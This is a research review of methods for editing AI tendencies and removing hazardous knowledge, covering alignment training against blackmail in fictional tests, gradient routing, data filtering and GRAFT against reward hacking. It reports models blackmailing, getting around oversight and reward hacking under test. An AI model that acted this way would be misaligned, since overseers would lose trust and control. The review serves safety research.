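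Training on these transcripts lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation. The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The new answers avoided the bad action and discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

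Training on another dataset of three million tokens reached the same level, though the data resembled the tests much less. In the dataset's conversations, the person faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around some oversight for a reasonable end, and the model only gives advice, without using tools or taking action itself.

Training on cases like the tests did not improve results on a separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice had the audit's best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other respects.

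The experiment changed both the type of conversation and the content of the answers, so it doesn't establish that advice generalizes and imitation doesn't. Claude rewrote every piece of advice using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no extra training. The content of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and the paper doesn't report what the same rewriting would have done for the test-like cases.

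Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary of experience at one company, not an experiment, but it comes from people who can inspect both the training and the model's activations. Lindsey lists the science of generalization as one of the team's current subjects.

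A more encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and in audits over several turns of conversation, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each failure, which may have discouraged narrow fixes. All ten failures already had public tests, so the result is weak evidence about tendencies that nobody has learned to measure.

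### Knowledge that changes a tendency

Kutasov and colleagues ran other experiments that complicate the simple division the evidence has fit so far, in which pre-training supplies knowledge and post-training determines how the model uses it. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it a short, general course of chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the documents resembled pre-training text and contained no demonstrations of the model's own behaviour.

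Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same material written as questions and answers. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. The documents as a whole clearly changed behaviour, but this correlation doesn't prove that knowing the constitution was the cause. The models had also read different amounts of text, which could have improved both recall and behaviour.

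What a model has read can also affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the usual alignment training, in which models trained on documents about a specification of the models' intended character. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described. An example of good conduct usually fits several principles, and the earlier reading seems to influence which of them the model learns.

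A model can apparently store a description of a character and its principles as fact without fully taking on the character. After training on the documents, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues found some of this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Beliefs learned from reactions

If documents can change behaviour, training on behaviour might also change what a model believes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this using Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice and how they explain events.

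The researchers wrote out three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, they trained an adapter on about 340 short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Almost none of the reactions named the belief. They did this in ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, then gave the models a questionnaire. Each item offered six replies, one for each belief.

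The analysis used only types of questions not covered in training, such as why something happened or what the respondent remembers about it. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training on that belief, they chose that reply 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

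The results on factual questions are the most useful for separating knowledge from tendency. When the models had to answer, the accuracy of the "incapable" and "capable" versions differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. When they could also choose "I don't know", the incapable version did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer. Both versions were trained, so part of this difference may come from the capable version becoming more likely to answer than the original model was.

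Here a tendency changed and the knowledge stayed. If a developer measured unlearning by how often a model says "I don't know", a model trained to doubt itself would seem to have forgotten things it still knew.

It is less clear that the models acquired a belief. Training on reactions changed how they explained events and what they said about themselves, as a belief would, but their judgements about other people shifted about as much as their judgements about themselves. The replies also depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of what the model learned therefore seems to be a general preference for certain kinds of reply, which is closer to a disposition than to a stored fact about itself. Wu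 and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses.

An experimenter can partly produce the tendency by intervening at one place in a model, but removing the component that seemed to hold it leaves most of it intact. Adding a single direction at one layer of a model that had not received this training reproduced, at best, 30% to 60% of the shift that training caused. The researchers also removed the part of an adapter specific to its belief. In Llama, this reduced the trained belief's share among replies of the same positive or negative kind from 51.1% to 44.8%. Chance is 33.3%, so the removal eliminated only about a third of the preference above chance.

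### A fact edit and a tendency edit side by side

The two kinds of edit differ most in scope. A developer can write down the intended result of an edit to the Space Needle's location, and such an edit usually applies too narrowly, missing synonyms or the reversed statement. It is harder to specify how widely a change to a tendency should apply, and training can make the change too narrow or too broad. Training on ten thousand examples of an AI resisting temptation barely changed Claude's behaviour in similar tests, while training on a few hundred reactions to events like late buses changed how often other models answered factual questions. The character implied by the examples seems to matter more than how many there are. None of the successful methods in *Teaching Claude Why* depended on knowing which layers hold the tendency.

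Fact edits are also more precise, at least in small numbers. A single ROME edit does little harm to neighbouring subjects, and a developer can list those subjects and check them. There is no obvious list of things to check after editing a tendency. In Wu and colleagues' tests, training on each of the three negative beliefs changed the models' confidence, trust in others and readiness to give up on hard problems. Developers need broad audits to find such effects, and those audits can cover only the situations that someone has thought of.

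A developer who has kept the original weights can easily reverse either kind of edit. For anyone else, the difficulty depends on what the edit left in the model. A model trained to refuse a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, so someone with access to the weights needs to change only the tendency to refuse. Edited facts can come back too, but in Guo and colleagues' test with athletes, fewer came back when the edit had targeted the lookup stage. Nobody has yet shown that the location of an edit makes a similar difference for a tendency.

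A change of context can also weaken a tendency, even if the weights stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one of the fictional tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The improvements from Kutasov and colleagues' documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether the new tendency would survive training that pushed against it.

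## Can training fix in advance where knowledge and tendencies go?

The methods so far start from a finished model, in which knowledge and tendencies already share the weights with everything else. Finding them afterwards is hard even when researchers optimize for it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into components, rewarding splits where deleting a component would erase one fact and spare the rest. It tried six settings on 34 facts, and none worked, even on the facts used to find the split. Weak edits left the facts intact, while stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's performance on general text.

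Researchers can instead decide, before a model learns anything, where it will store particular knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues did this with invented personal details to test unlearning methods. As a safeguard, a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to reserved weights and delete those weights before release.

### Routing the gradients

In ordinary training, the training program computes a gradient for every weight on each piece of text, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the prediction error. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, makes the size of this step depend on the text. If g is the gradient of weight w on text x, and η is the usual step size, the update is

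w ← w − η m(x, w) g.

The mask m is usually 1, which lets the weight learn from the text, or 0, which stops it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
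|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Active and learning | Active but not learning |
| Labelled as ordinary | Switched off | Active and learning |
| Unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |

The reserved weights are set to zero after training. Switching them off for some ordinary text during training prepares the model for this by teaching it to work without them. The other weights stay active on text about the unwanted subject, so the reserved ones don't have to learn English and can specialize in what is particular to that subject.

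The 2024 version blocked gradients at activations instead of at weights. This also disturbed the gradients of other weights, and it let the second matrix of each MLP learn from the unwanted text. In an online discussion, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that blocking at activations hurt the performance of a small story-writing model a lot, and said that masking at the weights does much better.

### Why unlabelled examples follow

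No developer can label every dangerous passage in a training set. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that incomplete labelling matters less than it seems, because once training on labelled examples has stored knowledge of a subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled examples on the same subject will mostly update those weights too. They call this absorption.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how training could fix in advance where knowledge goes. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the model adds the contributions of a reserved neuron and an ordinary one. Each contribution is the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and all four weights start at 0.1. Training on labelled examples then raises both of the reserved neuron's weights to 0.9. The output is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which leaves an error of 0.18.

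With the usual squared error, the gradient on a weight equals in size the error times the neuron's other weight. On an unlabelled example, the gradient is therefore 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 on each reserved weight and only 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 on each ordinary weight, so the reserved neuron takes most of the correction. It also leaves less error to correct. Without the labelled examples, the error would have been 0.98 and the gradient on each ordinary weight 0.098, more than five times as large.

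Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. After training, they turned off the masking and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text did. In the ordinary weights, the relative gradients were similar for both languages and only slightly larger for English. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

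Their measure of leakage is more convincing because it reflects what the model ended up learning. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the ordinary weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is far easier to tell apart from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology.

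### Leaving the data out

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the documents that contain it before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filter searched for documents containing terms linked to biological threats, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

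The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not many, and that someone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. Good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

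In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

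A model that had never seen the medical tokens could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. A model can evidently recognize a subject well enough to refuse questions about it without knowing much about it.

Any document the filter misses trains the whole network, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking with a filter that removed 99% of the Spanish. At any given level of English, the masked model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, as intended. But its English was slightly worse at the end of training, about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through.

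### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved the same small part of each layer as Wybitul and colleagues in their study of entanglement. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article only one label, so an article labelled as medicine or geography could still contain biology.

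The researchers compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had the least knowledge of biology. It also had more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. It needed about 6% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same level of general knowledge.

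Relearning biology took much longer after the reserved weights were deleted than after ordinary unlearning. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with no biology removed. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models needed 92 million each. By this test, deleting the reserved weights worked as well as strict filtering, which kept biology and the subjects around it out of the training data.

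The masked model may relearn more slowly than the weakly filtered one partly because its general ability is slightly lower, which could slow any learning. When the researchers compared it with weakly filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, both relearned at a similar pace in the later stages. The much larger gap between gradient masking and RMU doesn't depend on this comparison.

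All these results measure how well a model predicts text about biology, not what it could help someone do. The model was too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP. Its errors rose across many biology tokens, so a few extreme failures didn't drive the average.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

A developer might want to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and cybersecurity knowledge to a security company, and withhold both from the public. With filtering, each combination requires its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to produce all the combinations in one run with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

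GRAM adds a small extra MLP, or module, for each subject to every layer, beside the main MLP. For an input h, the combined output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h),

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns. The rest of the network takes part in the prediction but learns from only some of the batches. In the main experiment it learned from half of them, so the separation was a matter of degree. Some batches of general text also switched on a random module, to keep general performance stable whichever modules were active.

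The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp is an uncommon programming language, used here as a stand-in for specialized or proprietary code.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. In an early test with children's stories, the model's ratio on one topic was 0.61 with that topic's module off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without the topic. Neither ratio is close to zero, because a story on an unfamiliar topic is still mostly familiar English. The ratio was 0.99 on a topic whose module was on.

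In the 800-million-parameter models, switching off a module also had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. The removed knowledge was about as hard to relearn as it was after filtering. An unlearning method applied to a finished model lost most of its effect when tested for relearning. GRAM needed one training run to cover the five combinations the researchers compared, while filtering needed five.

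The researchers also tried a simpler method. They trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. Removing the adapters worked about as well as switching off GRAM's modules, so the basic result doesn't require routing during pretraining. But GRAM did better when several subjects were active at once. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas the adapters interfered with one another.

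GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the shared weights learned it. GRAM switched on all the modules for unlabelled text, and the relevant module seems to have absorbed much of what the model learned.

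Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratios for the removed subjects fell as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues caution that the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

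Resistance to relearning also rose with model size, but the test became easier to pass because every model got the same half a million tokens of further training, which was less relative to what the larger models had already seen. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at five billion parameters GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, did not fit the trend. The researchers attribute that mismatch to their choice of settings.

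Anthropic, which worked on the project with the research company AE Studio, describes the results as preliminary. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Routing during pretraining can't be applied to a model that is already trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within trained models that use a mixture of experts. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, each layer has 256 experts and the router sends each token to eight.

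The REX method first finds the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does. In every layer, it copies eight of these as new experts and weakens the eight it copied. Training then continues under routing rules that let hazardous text update only the new experts, while general text updates only the original ones and cannot use the new ones. The router learns from both kinds of text, with penalties that push hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them. Finally, the researchers delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

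The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning in the last three rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then light RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
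| Full model fine-tuned, then new experts deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| New experts deleted first, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary RMU, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The new experts took up some of the hazardous knowledge. Deleting them from Intern-S2 left its score at 64.3%, compared with 78.9% after deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts. But deletion alone left Qwen with about two thirds of its margin above chance, so most of the removal came from RMU.

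Jin and colleagues also put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model, which raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They take this as evidence that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But much of it must also have been elsewhere, since Qwen scored 62.9% without them before the cleaning. Part of the gain may have come from the experts letting the model avoid the noise that RMU had added.

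The paper emphasizes the fourth row of the table, where REX did far better than ordinary RMU. To get that result, the developer has to fine-tune the full model and then delete the new experts, along with any hazardous knowledge they picked up during fine-tuning. The fifth row shows what happens when someone fine-tunes the public version, which lacks those experts. In Qwen and Intern-S2, fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology restored the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but not the knowledge that deletion had removed, so the score returned almost exactly to its level before the RMU cleaning.

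REX also lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for more than half of the drop.

### Confining reward hacking

Some tendencies arise after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, when a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is badly specified, the model may learn to earn it without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Developers use monitors to flag such answers, but no monitor catches all of them.

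In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor to decide which weights learn, without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters, called retain and forget, to every MLP. Both adapters learn from an answer unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter learns, with a doubled update. The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on separate tasks that can't be hacked. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

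GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Before the deletion, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, the rate for all kinds of hacks, including those the monitor couldn't detect, was close to zero. On a version of the game that couldn't be hacked, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

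Adding and deleting an adapter is not enough to get this result. When both adapters learned from every answer, deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%. Subtracting reward for flagged answers instead left the model hacking on about 26% of attempts. Preventative persona steering reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the steered model solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with GRAFT.

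Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why hacks that the monitor misses don't end up in the retain adapter. A model that already earns reward from one kind of hack has less to gain from discovering another. The forget adapter may also make unflagged hacks likely already, which leaves little error for training to correct, or it may absorb most of each update. These last two explanations correspond to the two effects in the toy example with reserved neurons. The evidence for absorption is weak, because the gradients did not separate clearly between the adapters in exploratory tests, whereas they did for Shilov and colleagues.

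GRAFT can also fail. If the model starts hacking on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for training to strengthen. Some of what it learns about the real task may go into the forget adapter and be lost when the adapter is deleted. Deleting the adapter also won't remove unflagged hacks that have too little in common with the flagged ones.

A second experiment used Qwen3-32B and a fixed set of coding transcripts, half of which contained reward hacking. Only a fifth of the hacking transcripts had labels. When explicitly told to hack, the model trained with GRAFT never did so on 99 tasks. The model trained without routing hacked about 80% of the time, while the untrained model and one trained with all the hacking transcripts removed each did so about 30% of the time. Without the instruction, most methods gave hacking rates below about 5%, so the benefit of GRAFT was unclear. Each method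 had only one training run.

The retain adapter must have learned something that reduces hacking. Deleting the forget adapter can't by itself explain the fall from 30% to zero, since the untrained model had no such adapter. The weights beneath the retain adapter were frozen, so they still contain whatever led the untrained model to hack when asked.

### Missing labels, larger models and knowledge from elsewhere

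The experiments with missing labels mostly removed them at random, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier might recognize virology papers but miss the same information in a forum post or laboratory manual. Absorption would then have to carry over from one kind of text to another. GRAFT handled a systematic blind spot well in the arithmetic game, but Roland and colleagues list such labelling errors as an open question for pretraining.

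Rathi and Radford warn that although filtering has so far worked better as models grow, the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Gradient masking might protect against this, since Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell as models grew, but they measured it only in models of up to 64 million parameters. Whether the separation would survive post-training is also unknown.

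Training compute is a smaller obstacle. A 6% compute penalty is substantial for a model that is expensive to train, but GRAM uses much less compute than training a separate model for each group of users. Its developers expect more trouble from the engineering, which would complicate a production system.

Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Shilov and colleagues expect the same after gradient masking. A capable model might also work out missing facts from the chemistry and biology it still knows.

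In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' post, one respondent argued that removal would still be useful, because supplying or deriving the knowledge takes extra computation and gives the developer something to monitor. Both benefits apply when people use the model through a company's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor anything, and only the extra computation remains. How much is needed will depend on how well the model reasons, which experiments on models of a few billion parameters can't show.

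### Tendencies that come from pretraining

GRAFT confines a tendency that appears during a known stage of training, in answers that a monitor can partly recognize. A tendency from pretraining is harder to confine because it may not come from a distinct set of documents. Flattery, deceit and obedience appear throughout novels, forums and news reports, while biological threats appear in a small and fairly distinct part of the training data.

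O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering training data works better for some purposes than others. Removing text about biological threats gave lasting protection, but removing toxic and other harmful text did not do so consistently, and after safety training the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The researchers speculate that precise knowledge depends on a small set of documents, whereas a model can show a tendency such as toxicity without any precise knowledge. A model may also need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

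Rathi and Radford are more hopeful, and suggest that their results probably extend to filtering for alignment, for example by reducing the number of stories in which AI systems turn against people. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail in fictional tests partly to what it had learned from such stories. A developer could label these stories and route them to reserved weights, but none of these gradient-routing experiments tried to confine a tendency during pretraining. Even if the routing worked, the model could still learn about betrayal from stories about people, and deleting the reserved weights might make it worse at recognizing an AI that misbehaves.
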